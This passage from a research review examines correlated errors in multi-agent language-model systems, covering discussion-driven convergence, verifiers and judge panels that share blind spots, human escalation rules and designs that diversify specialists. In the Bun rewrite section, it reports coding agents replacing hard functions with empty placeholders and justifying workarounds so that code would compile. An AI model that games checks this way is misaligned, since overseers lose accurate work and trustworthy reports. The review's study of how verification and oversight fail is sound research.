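| Mixed models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
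| Same model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Same model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Only mixed groups whose members had the same information improved significantly, and that improvement would not remain significant after correction for the four comparisons. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of one model gain little from one another because their errors are correlated, but they did not test whether mixed groups improved significantly more than same-model groups. When all members had the same information, nearly all of the same-model groups' decline came from the Gemini groups, whose log loss rose by 0.052. The GPT-5 and Claude groups barely changed. The result may therefore be due as much to Gemini's response to discussion as to the lack of variety.

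The experiment was also a weak test of whether agents benefit from pooling evidence. The background summaries did not significantly improve forecasts even before discussion, so agents had little to gain from sharing them.

Schneider and Schramm do not report how much the forecasts converged, but the formula for averages shows that knowing this would not settle whether discussion had helped. If the three agents in the earlier example, with forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, all move to 0.6, their mean error falls from 0.22 to 0.16 and their spread falls from 0.06 to zero. The group's error stays at 0.16. The average member has improved, but someone who uses only the group's forecast is no better or worse off.

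The group's error changes only if the average moves. If the agent at 0.9 has the best evidence and discussion brings all three agents to 0.8, the error falls to 0.04, but it rises to 0.36 if they all move to 0.4. Similarly, the result of a vote does not change when a minority joins the majority. Discussion lowered the accuracy of Wynn and colleagues' votes because it sometimes changed the group's answer.

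Convergence can do harm even when the average forecast doesn't change, because it hides the earlier disagreement. Forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 show that the question needs more research, whereas three forecasts of 0.6 suggest to the planner that it is settled. Murphy's forecasting system moves its forecast towards a prior probability when its runs disagree, and it would lose that signal if each run had access to the others' outputs before forecasting.

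### When the planner is the shared influence

The evidence on errors before communication applies to most planner-led teams, because their specialists are often copies of one model. If that model has learned an outdated fact about a company, every specialist may rely on it. But the specialists usually answer different questions, so their shared mistake may not produce matching answers. For example, if the model has learned that the company owns a subsidiary it has since sold, one specialist could overstate the company's revenue by including the subsidiary's, while another could leave out a lawsuit over the sale.

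The discussion experiments apply less directly to systems with a central planner. A specialist that reads the planner's synthesis instead of its peers' answers may see only a single conclusion, even when one of those peers disagrees. This could make the synthesis more persuasive than the separate answers. But a planner that reports the disagreement fairly could leave specialists better informed than a long discussion would.

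Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this influence in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*. In each round, their agents scored a piece of work and gave reasons, an orchestrator combined the results, and all the agents received the combined text before scoring again. The researchers repeated each five-round run ten times. In one task, four reviewers assessed whether code was ready, and the orchestrator rewrote it in response. In another, three reviewers assessed scientific papers, while one agent summarised the discussion and another replied as the paper's author.

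In most settings, the variance of the agents' scores fell to about half its initial value or less. Average scores also drifted towards the ends of the scale, sometimes by half a point, and changed less with each round. Mixing different models did not remove the harms attributed to this convergence.

The main results do not include a comparison in which agents scored the work repeatedly without seeing the synthesis, so it is unclear how much of the convergence the synthesis caused. In the coding task, the work also changed between rounds. If the orchestrator fixes faults that only one reviewer had noticed, all four reviewers should give higher and more similar scores. The system reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but some kinds of flaw became more common in code that the reviewers rated as ready, and several of these kinds were the same across different models.

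Paper reviews give stronger grounds for concern because the agents were assessing a fixed submission. Over the rounds, average scores for different research areas moved further apart, and the same areas were at a disadvantage across models. However, the author's replies gave reviewers new text to consider, and some areas may have better papers than others.

In another task, screening job applicants, the system joined the agents' reports and gave them to every agent, with no orchestrator to synthesise them. Ganesh and colleagues instructed one agent to favour certain groups for two rounds, then removed the instruction. The bias spread to the other agents and remained after the instruction was removed. An error can therefore persist into later rounds after its source is gone, but this result concerns shared reports, not a planner's summary of them.

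None of these experiments tests the effect of a planner's brief, because the researchers fixed the agents' roles in advance. Xie and colleagues' experiments with an outdated notice show that a manager's error can spread to a whole team, but they don't test whether an ordinary, accurate brief makes specialists' reasoning more alike.

A direct test could give the same question to two sets of specialists. One set would receive only the question and their assigned areas of research, while the other would also receive the planner's initial view, much as Chai and colleagues' solvers receive the planner's notes. Recording every answer before the synthesis would show whether the planner's view makes the answers more alike, and scoring them would show whether it raises or lowers the average score.

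### When agreement reflects better evidence

Two ideal decision-makers with the same evidence would give the same probability. Agents should therefore agree more after sharing what they know, and any remaining disagreement may only be noise. For example, if one specialist finds that a company has repaid its largest loan and the planner tells the others, their forecasts will become more alike and probably more accurate.

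Agreement is easy to mistake for copying, as Spiro's test of human forecasters illustrates. The community's movements had a correlation of 0.20 with the models' forecasts, which looked like influence until the analysis accounted for the events themselves. Both groups were partly right, so when the community moved towards the truth, it also tended to move towards the models. The mixed groups in Schneider and Schramm's experiment may be another case, since their forecasts improved after they read one another's reasons.

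An experiment to distinguish learning from conformity would have to separate evidence from conclusions. It could give some agents their peers' sources without the forecasts, and give others the forecasts without the sources. Convergence among the agents given sources would suggest that they were responding to evidence. Convergence among the agents given forecasts would be harder to interpret, because a reliable agent's forecast is also evidence. Researchers would have to check the accuracy of the new forecasts to tell whether the agents had given their peers' forecasts the right weight.

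## Whether a checking agent catches the errors

If models tend to make the same mistakes, a model that checks another's work may overlook errors it would have made itself. In two sets of measurements on agent work, language-model checkers missed between a third and two-fifths of the faulty results. Tests and outside sources can expose errors that all the models share, but only in the cases they cover.

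### Four kinds of check

Suppose a specialist tells the planner that the investor's company has no large debts falling due next year, when in fact a loan falls due in March. Four kinds of check might catch the mistake:

| Check | What it adds | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The planner rereads the report | A second look by an agent that has the investor's request | The report never mentions the loan, so nothing looks wrong |
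| A separate agent using the same model | A fresh context, and possibly the original filings | It misreads the same footnote for the same reason |
| A different model | Different training, and so some different mistakes | Both models misunderstand the same accounting term |
| An outside test or source | Evidence that none of the agents wrote | The register it consults doesn't cover this kind of loan |

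The kinds can overlap. AIA Forecaster's supervisor, for example, both reread the agents' reasoning and ran its own searches.

Ao and colleagues also apply their limit on delegation to checking. Rereading the report cannot help an ideal decision-maker, which has already drawn every conclusion the report supports, but looking up the loan in a register can, because the result depends on the loan itself and not only on the report's text.

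A checking agent's usefulness also depends on who already has the evidence. A separate agent that goes back to the filings can give the planner a fact that the specialist's report left out, even though the team as a whole has already seen that fact.

Models sometimes overlook things, so rereading can help even without new evidence. If a model overlooks a footnote in 20% of readings, and these oversights are independent, it will overlook the footnote on both of two readings only 4% of the time. But if the model misunderstands an accounting term in the footnote, it will probably misunderstand it again. Rereading should therefore correct oversights more often than misunderstandings.

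### Models checking their own answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. It also argued that researchers should compare self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation, such as voting among several answers. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available, and can also work after training on many examples.

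Later work suggests that models sometimes have the knowledge to correct an error but don't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted errors in a model's own output or in text presented as coming from elsewhere. Models often corrected an error in the outside text but left the same error in their own. The paper's measure of this blind spot averaged 64.5% across the main group of models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted some models to correct it.

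A reviewer that starts in a new session might avoid this problem, because the work is presented to it as somebody else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes such reviews for this reason, but does not directly measure whether they remove the blind spot. Yan found at Cognition that the review agent worked best without the coding agent's history, which fits this explanation. But a new session is unlikely to help with a false belief that comes from training, because the reviewer will have the same belief.

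### Errors that the verifier shares

Shared errors can have a large effect on a check. Suppose 20% of the specialists' outputs are wrong and a verifier catches 80% of those errors. Then 4% of all outputs are wrong and undetected.

Now suppose half of the errors come from blind spots that the verifier shares, and it catches only 20% of those. The errors it misses from this half make up 8% of all outputs, and those it misses from the other half make up 2%, for a total of 10%. Someone who tested the verifier only on the other half would still report a detection rate of 80%.

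A verifier can also reject correct work. *E-valuator* (2025) calls the share of successful runs that a verifier wrongly flags its false alarm rate. With a rate of 10%, the two cases look like this:

| Share of all outputs | No shared blind spots | Half of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 72% | 72% |
| Correct but rejected | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong and rejected | 16% | 10% |
| Wrong but accepted | 4% | 10% |
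| **Error rate among accepted outputs** | **5.3%** | **12.2%** |

Every false alarm requires at least one more attempt, which may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With shared blind spots, 44% of the rejected outputs were correct, compared with a third without shared blind spots.

A second verifier with the same blind spots would help little. If the system accepts only outputs that both verifiers pass, and the verifiers differ only on errors outside their shared blind spots, the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted falls from 10% to 8.4%. If their false alarms are independent, the share that are correct but rejected nearly doubles, to 15.2%.

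Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges are more lenient towards models that resemble them. Their similarity measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement uses the probabilities that each model gives to the possible answers. The expected agreement assumes that the models err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, it is

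0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.653

If the models actually agree on 76% of the questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. As with the earlier measures of shared errors, a tempting wrong option can raise the score even if the models are otherwise unrelated.

Nine judge models then marked other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, with most of the larger judges at the lower end.

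One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But the judges had to rely on their own knowledge, so they may have accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The correlations are consistent with either explanation. In both cases, a verifier is likely to be too lenient when it and the specialists are copies of one model.

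### Panels of judges

Using several judges helps less than you would expect from their number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By the formula for the effective number of agents, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

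All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, and the annotators often disagreed. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

More recent judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap heavily. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 could choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With error rates of about 8%, when one judge was wrong, a given other judge was also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). The three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than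 a typical judge alone.

A larger panel that included weaker open-weight models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time. The weaker judges made different mistakes from the stronger ones, but they also made more of them.

### Detection rates in agent work

Checking an agent's work can require following dozens of actions, so results from single questions or pairs of responses may not carry over. *ARE* (2025) compared two verifiers with human labels on 450 agent runs. One, a language model that read the agent's actions and the criteria for success, agreed with the labels 72% of the time and tended to accept runs too readily. It accepted 83% of the successful runs, but only 53% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. These figures imply that it also accepted about a third of the failed runs.

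The other verifier used structured checks against a known correct set of actions and agreed with the labels 98% of the time. Such checks are useful for testing agents, but a planner doing a new task has no known solution to compare with.

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on command-line tasks, using agents that could run commands to check their own work. For each run, they reconstructed the earliest complete solution, scored it with the task's official tests, and compared that score with the result of the agent's own check.

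The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs, so they rarely missed errors by failing to check. Their checks caught 61% of the incorrect solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, but only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

Only 52% of the solutions that passed the check were correct, largely because the published rates imply that only about 31% of the first solutions were correct. If 80% had been correct, about 90% of those passing the same check would have been correct. A pass is therefore less reliable on a difficult task, even if the verifier is equally good at catching errors there.

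The agents also failed to fix many of the errors they found. On average, they repaired 49% of the errors they detected, with a range from 24% to 76% across models. Combining the average detection and repair rates shows that they detected and repaired only about 30% of the incorrect first solutions.

These checks could provide new evidence, since running a program may reveal something that rereading its code does not. But the agents chose what to run. In one example, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start, and the script misread the database's address. The agent found the fault by trying an address with a port number. If it had assumed that addresses never include a port number, it would have had no reason to run that test.

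Training can improve this kind of checking. Luo and colleagues let a small model produce a first solution, had a stronger model check and repair it, and trained the small model on the stronger one's part of the successful runs. Success rates rose by 10 to 17 percentage points over the untrained models. Training on runs the stronger model had carried out from the beginning helped less, perhaps because those runs contained different mistakes from those the small model makes.

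The evidence needed to correct an error often seems to be available before a run fails. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 72% of the 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. A language model annotated the runs, so these figures may include its mistakes. We also can't calculate a detection rate from them, because the sample would have excluded runs in which a check led to a successful repair.

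Still, a verifier that reread the log and acted on what it found might have saved some of these runs without new evidence. Restarting from an earlier point would have been less useful. By the paper's assessment, a restart would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the restarted agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

A verifier is more useful if it identifies the first mistake as well as recognising that a run failed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) therefore scores verifiers on both. It also measures whether agents succeed more often when a verifier chooses among several of their attempts, which is closer to what a planner needs.

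None of these measurements compares a verifier that uses the specialist's own model with one that uses a different model. The case for a different model therefore rests mostly on evidence from exam questions and paired responses, where leading models shared many errors even when different companies had built them.

### A rewrite checked by a million assertions

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger project that combined reviewing agents with outside tests. Bun is a program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and makes the model, so this is a company's account of its own product.

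Sumner and a set of scripted workflows did most of what a planner would do. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change without the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case, they caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

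The reviewers' instructions mattered too. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders and writing long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the problem stopped within a few hours.

The code also had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million assertions (individual checks of a result) on each of three operating systems. Sumner merged the new version only when every test passed, and says the team didn't skip or delete any.

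Bun's tests were a strong check because they existed before the agents received any instructions. They could therefore expose a mistake in the translation guide that every agent had followed. SAGE's evaluator could not expose a similar mistake in a subtask, because it uses the subtask as its standard.

Even so, the rewrite introduced at least 19 regressions, or faults in features that had worked before. Sumner reports that his team has fixed them all. Several illustrate what a test suite can miss:

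- Rust left one step out of the release version but not the debugging version, so a feature that updates web pages during development worked in one and sometimes broke in the other.
- A placeholder value reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test did.
- The same change made it possible to reach an old indexing error, which the agents had faithfully copied from the Zig code.

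The copied error is another kind of shared blind spot, because tests that check whether the new program behaves like the old one are unlikely to find a fault that both contain.

The tests also rejected correct work. One test required Bun to report an error when it read data nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version needed less memory per level and read the data without an error, so it failed the test.

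The program could pass every test and still be insecure or mishandle unusual input. After the merge, the team did 11 rounds of security review and began feeding automatically generated input to Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret code and data files. This input led to about 15 proposed fixes.

The project also does not show how much the reviewing agents contributed. Sumner does not say how many errors they caught or how the rewrite would have gone without them. The 19 regressions include only those that people had found by July.

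Public use is a further test of the Rust version. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used it since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic had released the Rust version.

Few planner-led systems have such extensive tests for their work. A verifier could compare the figures in an investor's report with the company's filings, but no test can determine whether the report gives enough weight to shrinking margins.

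### When to pass a case to a person

Ao and colleagues derive a rule that a system should pass a case to a human reviewer when the expected loss from its best automatic decision is greater than the expected loss from review. The loss from review includes the reviewer's time, any delay and the errors that the reviewer misses.

Suppose a wrong report costs the investor $10,000. Review costs $400, and 2% of reviewed reports are still wrong, which adds an expected loss of $200. Review is worthwhile when the chance that a report is wrong before review exceeds 6%.

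In the earlier example without shared blind spots, 5.3% of accepted reports were wrong, so the system should send them without review. With shared blind spots, 12.2% were wrong, and the expected loss of $1,220 would justify having a person review every accepted report. The verifier's verdict is the same in both cases, so the system cannot use the verdict alone to decide whether a person should review the reports.

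Ao and colleagues also argue against sending a case to a person merely because the agents disagree or have discussed it for many rounds. Disagreement can be a useful sign of risk, but a rule that relies on it will miss errors that all the agents share. In the earlier example of a faulty brief, unanimous verdicts were wrong more often than four-to-one verdicts.

The rule requires an estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong, and the verifier's confidence is a poor guide to errors it cannot recognise. People could instead check a random sample of accepted reports. In a sample of 300, error rates of 5.3% and 12.2% would produce about 16 and 37 wrong reports, a difference usually large enough to tell the two rates apart. Checking only rejected reports would reveal false alarms but none of the errors that the verifier missed.

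The reviewer needs the investor's original request and the filings as well as the finished report. A reviewer who sees only the statement that no large debts fall due next year has no more reason to question it than the planner did. Checking the extra material would make each review slower, but it would give the reviewer a chance to find the March loan.

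## Designs that keep the specialists' answers different

Checking can miss errors that the checker shares with the specialists. Another approach is to make the specialists less likely to share errors, so that a vote, an average or a synthesis can remove more of them. Designers have tried giving the specialists different evidence, models or roles. They can also change how the planner collects and weighs the answers.

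Mixing models of similar accuracy seems to help a little, while different role prompts on one model barely reduce shared errors. Splitting the evidence is promising, but the measured gain is no larger than the variation between runs. Most of the tests used groups without a planner:

| What varies | Main extra cost | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence each agent reads | Several model calls per question | A panel without a planner |
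| The model | Access to several good models | Mostly groups without a planner |
| Only chance, in repeated samples from one model | One call per sample | Groups with an aggregator but no planner |
| The role each agent plays | Little beyond running several agents | Panels without a planner |
| When agents see one another's answers | Little | Groups without a planner |
| How the planner splits the task | About twice the specialists' work | Apparently nowhere |
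| The weight each answer receives | A record of past results | A fixed set of forecasters without a planner |

### Different evidence

If every specialist reads the same articles, one misleading article can mislead them all. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel called InfoDelphi, whose agents read partly different documents, on 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Each question had up to 30 documents collected in advance.

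InfoDelphi ranks the documents by how well their words match the question. It gives the top half to all three agents and divides the rest among them, one document at a time. With 30 documents, each agent reads 15 shared ones and five that no other agent receives. Each agent gives a probability and its reasons, reads the other agents' probabilities and reasons, and forecasts again. The final forecast is an average that gives more weight to probabilities further from 50%.

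These are the Brier scores with GPT-5.4-mini:

| Version | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Split evidence, one forecast each | 0.206 |
| Split evidence, two forecasts, sharing only probabilities | 0.211 |
| Split evidence, two forecasts, sharing reasons too | 0.178 |
| The same, with a third forecast | 0.196 |
| The same as the 0.178 version, but with documents dealt at random | 0.188 |
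| The same as the 0.178 version, but with all documents shared | 0.193 |
| One agent with all the documents | 0.216 |
| One agent with no documents | 0.201 |

Li, Tao and colleagues report an improvement of 12% to 18% over the strongest competing methods. The fairest comparison is with the version in which all agents read everything, where the improvement is about 8% (from 0.193 to 0.178).

Even that difference may owe much to chance. In three separate runs with the same model, the split-evidence system averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The 0.178 therefore looks like a good run, and the average is only 0.004 better than the single score for shared evidence. The system did better with DeepSeek-V3.2, averaging 0.163, but no shared-evidence version was tested with that model for comparison.

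Splitting the evidence among agents helped only when they exchanged reasons. In one case, three agents estimated the probability that investors would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a sale of the cryptocurrency Monad. Two had read about heavy demand and answered 97% and 93%. The third had a page from the exchange Coinbase showing commitments of $276 million, and answered 1%. A vote on these first answers would have been wrong, but after reading the third agent's reasons, the other two changed their answers to 1%.

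Giving each agent private documents is less useful when the documents all contain the same information. In one case, three agents forecast whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November. All three had read about strikes in June, and each answered 98%. Discussion raised their combined forecast to 99.6%, but the prediction market resolved to "no". The agents had probably misunderstood the market's rules.

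Li, Tao and colleagues also derive how much splitting should reduce error correlation. They treat each agent's error as a mixture of a shared part, with weight ρ, and a private part, with weight 1 − ρ. If the parts are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between two agents' errors is

ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²)

With ρ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5, so three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. But the same assumptions imply that making half of an agent's evidence private halves its error variance, even though the agent then reads fewer documents. The Iran question also shows that errors from private documents are not always independent.

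Some of the documents contained the answer. In the paper's main example, one agent cited a Polymarket page showing that the question had already resolved to "no", while a single agent with all the documents gave "yes" a 95% probability. Splitting the documents among agents may have helped partly because an agent with fewer documents was more likely to notice the leaked answer. Noticing it is useful, but that is a different skill from forecasting.

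AIA Forecaster scored 0.247 on the same benchmark, worse than one agent with all the documents. This is a poor test of the system because its agents and supervisor had to use the fixed documents instead of searching, and search made the biggest difference to the original system.

InfoDelphi makes six model calls per question, compared with one for a single agent. A planner could divide documents among specialists in a similar way, but it would risk separating facts that matter only together, such as a loan due in March and a credit line that expires in February. Giving every specialist the most relevant documents reduces this risk if the planner can identify those documents before work begins.

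### Different models

Different models can make different mistakes from the same evidence. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, asked how to divide a budget of five forecasts among five models. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting.

The five forecasts can be divided among the models in 101 ways if no more than three come from one model. Each mix was scored on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, on a scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and certainty in the right answer earns 100. The best mix had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

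Each model's contribution was measured by removing it and finding the best mix of the others. Removing Grok worsened the result by 1.7 points, or about 0.012 in log loss. Removing the specially trained model worsened it by 0.6 points, and removing either GPT-5 or Gemini worsened it by less than 0.1. Grok ranked only third in accuracy on its own, so its value to the group came largely from useful differences between its forecasts and the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini made similar forecasts, and either could largely replace the other.

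Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the best use of five forecasts never takes them all from one model, but a limit of three per model had already ruled that out. Their scoring also favoured mixing, because it represented each model by the average of three forecasts. The winning mix therefore drew on 12 forecasts, while a single model could draw on only three. They chose the best mix using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals.

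The result is still plausible. In Schneider and Schramm's experiment, mixed groups also had a lower log loss than same-model groups before any discussion. But the gain from mixing models can be small when they all rely on the same evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had GPT-4o, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model judge how prediction markets should resolve. The models' errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69. Combining the models raised accuracy by about one percentage point, rather than the nine or so expected if their errors had been independent. The paper attributes the shared errors mainly to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading retrieved evidence, which changing the model would not fix.

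In systems with a planner, the main evidence on mixing models comes from the trial by Kim and colleagues, which mostly paired strong and weak models from the same company.

### Repeated samples from the best model

Mixing models often means including weaker ones. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design in which several models answer a request, and other models read all the answers and write improved ones. A team of open-source models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. In this test, a model based on GPT-4 compares answers with reference answers.

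Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether teams of different models do well because they mix models. They compared six answers from six different models with six answers from the best of those models, using the same model to combine the answers in both cases. The mixed team scored 59.1%, the best model's six combined answers scored 65.7%, and a single answer from the best model scored 53.1%.

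The six models' individual scores ranged from 25.4% to 53.1%, with an average of about 37%. The comparison therefore shows that six good answers are better than one good answer and five weaker ones. It is weaker evidence about mixing models of similar quality. The choice of the best model also relied on scores from the same test, which favours repeated samples.

In further experiments, Li, Lin and colleagues varied the accuracy of the individual answers and their diversity, measured as the effective number of distinct responses. Increasing either one raised the team's score when the other stayed the same, but accuracy had the larger effect. Across three tests of general knowledge, code and mathematics, a one-standard-deviation increase raised the score by 2.6 to 4.7 points for accuracy and by 1.4 to 2.8 points for diversity.

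They also tested two models with almost equal accuracy on the knowledge questions, a small Llama model (66.4%) and a small Qwen model (66.2%). The team scored 71.3% with six Llama answers, 69.0% with six Qwen answers, and 70.7% with three of each. Repeated samples from Llama did best, but the models' individual scores gave little reason to prefer Llama. Picking one model at random for all six answers would have averaged 70.1%, slightly below the mixed team.

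Mixing models can also help when they have different strengths. On questions from all three tests, two mixes beat six samples from the best all-round model, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Using the best model for each test scored 62.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best mix. A planner that can recognise the type of task might therefore gain more from sending it to the best model for it than from asking several.

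If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, taking more samples makes a vote among them more likely to choose that answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as samples increase, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. The paper found correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between samples from one model. Even at 0.53, the share of correct votes varies more than it would with two independent voters.

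### When a weaker specialist helps

The case for mixing and the case for repeated samples can both be right, depending on how much weaker the added model is and how closely its errors follow those of the best one. Suppose a planner averages two estimates of next year's revenue with equal weights, and neither estimate is biased. The better specialist's error has variance 1, the weaker specialist's error has variance *v*, and the two errors have covariance *c*. The variance of the average is

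(1 + *v* + 2*c*) / 4

This is lower than the better specialist's variance, which is 1, only if *v* + 2*c* is below 3.

If *v* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.5, then *v* + 2*c* = 2.5 and the average has a variance of 0.875, so the weaker specialist helps even though its variance is 50% higher. If *v* = 2 and *c* = 0.8, then *v* + 2*c* = 3.6 and the average has a variance of 1.15, so the planner would do better to ignore the weaker specialist.

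The planner could also use its second call to ask the better model again. If two samples from that model have errors with covariance *s*, their average has a variance of (2 + 2*s*) / 4. The weaker specialist is the better choice only if

*v* + 2*c* < 1 + 2*s*

In the example where the weaker specialist helped, this requires *s* to be above 0.75. A weaker model is therefore worth adding when the best model mostly repeats its own errors, but not when its samples already vary a lot.

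Li, Lin and colleagues combined 30 answers from the small Qwen model, then added a second model. Accuracy rose by about 2% when the second model was Llama, which was as accurate as Qwen, and fell by more than 1.5% when it was a model that was 5% less accurate. Their system combined the answers by written synthesis, so the formula for averages applies only loosely. Weaker models may also have done more harm than good in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, where a 15-model vote was less accurate than the best single model.

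Finding a good partner is harder than the formula suggests because, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found, the models closest to the best one in accuracy also tend to share its errors. The choice matters less if the specialists are weighted unequally. In the example where *v* = 2 and *c* = 0.8, giving the weaker specialist one-seventh of the weight lowers the variance to 0.97, slightly better than leaving it out. But the planner would need good estimates of both *v* and *c* to find that weight.

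### Different roles on one model

The simplest way to make a team look diverse is to give copies of one model different roles, such as credit analyst, industry expert and sceptic. A role changes a copy's vocabulary, its emphasis and the order in which it addresses points, but adds no knowledge. The copies will therefore probably repeat any falsehood the model has learned, in different words.

A role can still prevent oversights by directing attention. For example, a copy of the model told to look for debt may notice a footnote that the other copies skip.

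Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, tested how much difference roles make in medical diagnosis. In their system, a model reads a case and creates five medical specialists suited to it. The specialists list possible diagnoses independently, then discuss the combined list and vote. With a Qwen model, the correlation between two agents' errors was 0.690 when they had the same role and 0.648 when their roles differed. With a Gemma model, the figures were 0.667 and 0.644. By the formula for averages, five Qwen agents with different roles are equivalent to 1.39 independent agents, compared with 1.33 for five with the same role.

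The team of agents still found more of the correct diagnoses than a single agent, by 4 to 12 percentage points with every model except the smallest. Coburn and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of specialists, because 35 repeated samples from the Qwen model did not do as well. But they combined those samples by majority vote, which discards diagnoses that only a few samples mention, whereas the team listed every agent's suggestions before discussing them. Keeping rare suggestions may explain more of the gain than the specialist roles do, and a system could also keep them when it uses repeated samples.

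They also report that the team helped most on hard cases. In the quarter of cases where the single agent had done worst, the F1 score, a combined measure of correct and false diagnoses, rose from 0.212 to 0.363. Some of that rise probably reflects the single agent's bad luck on those cases. On the easiest quarter, the team's list contained a larger share of wrong diagnoses than the single agent's.

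Some roles reduce the overlap between agents' errors more than others. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gave agents the roles of advocate, domain expert and sceptic, and measured how often they were wrong on the same items in six datasets. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the sceptic's ranged from 0.29 on one dataset to 0.98 on another.

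A sceptic may differ from an advocate because it has a higher threshold of evidence for accepting a claim. It would then reject some false claims that the advocate accepts, but also some true ones, which lowers the correlation between their answers without adding any knowledge. Whether this helps depends on whether accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one, and on how the planner uses the sceptic's objections.

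Roles are likely to matter more when they lead agents to different sources. A credit analyst that searches loan agreements has different evidence from an industry expert that searches trade journals. But different roles don't guarantee different sources. In Chai and colleagues' S&P 500 example, specialists with different angles relied on the same two closing prices.

### Changing how the planner works

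A planner can ask every specialist for an answer before any of them sees another's. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents tended to succeed and fail on the same questions more often when they worked in a chain or debated than when they answered independently, though the pattern varied between tests. Collecting independent answers first preserves any early disagreement, although agents that succeed and fail together are not necessarily less accurate.

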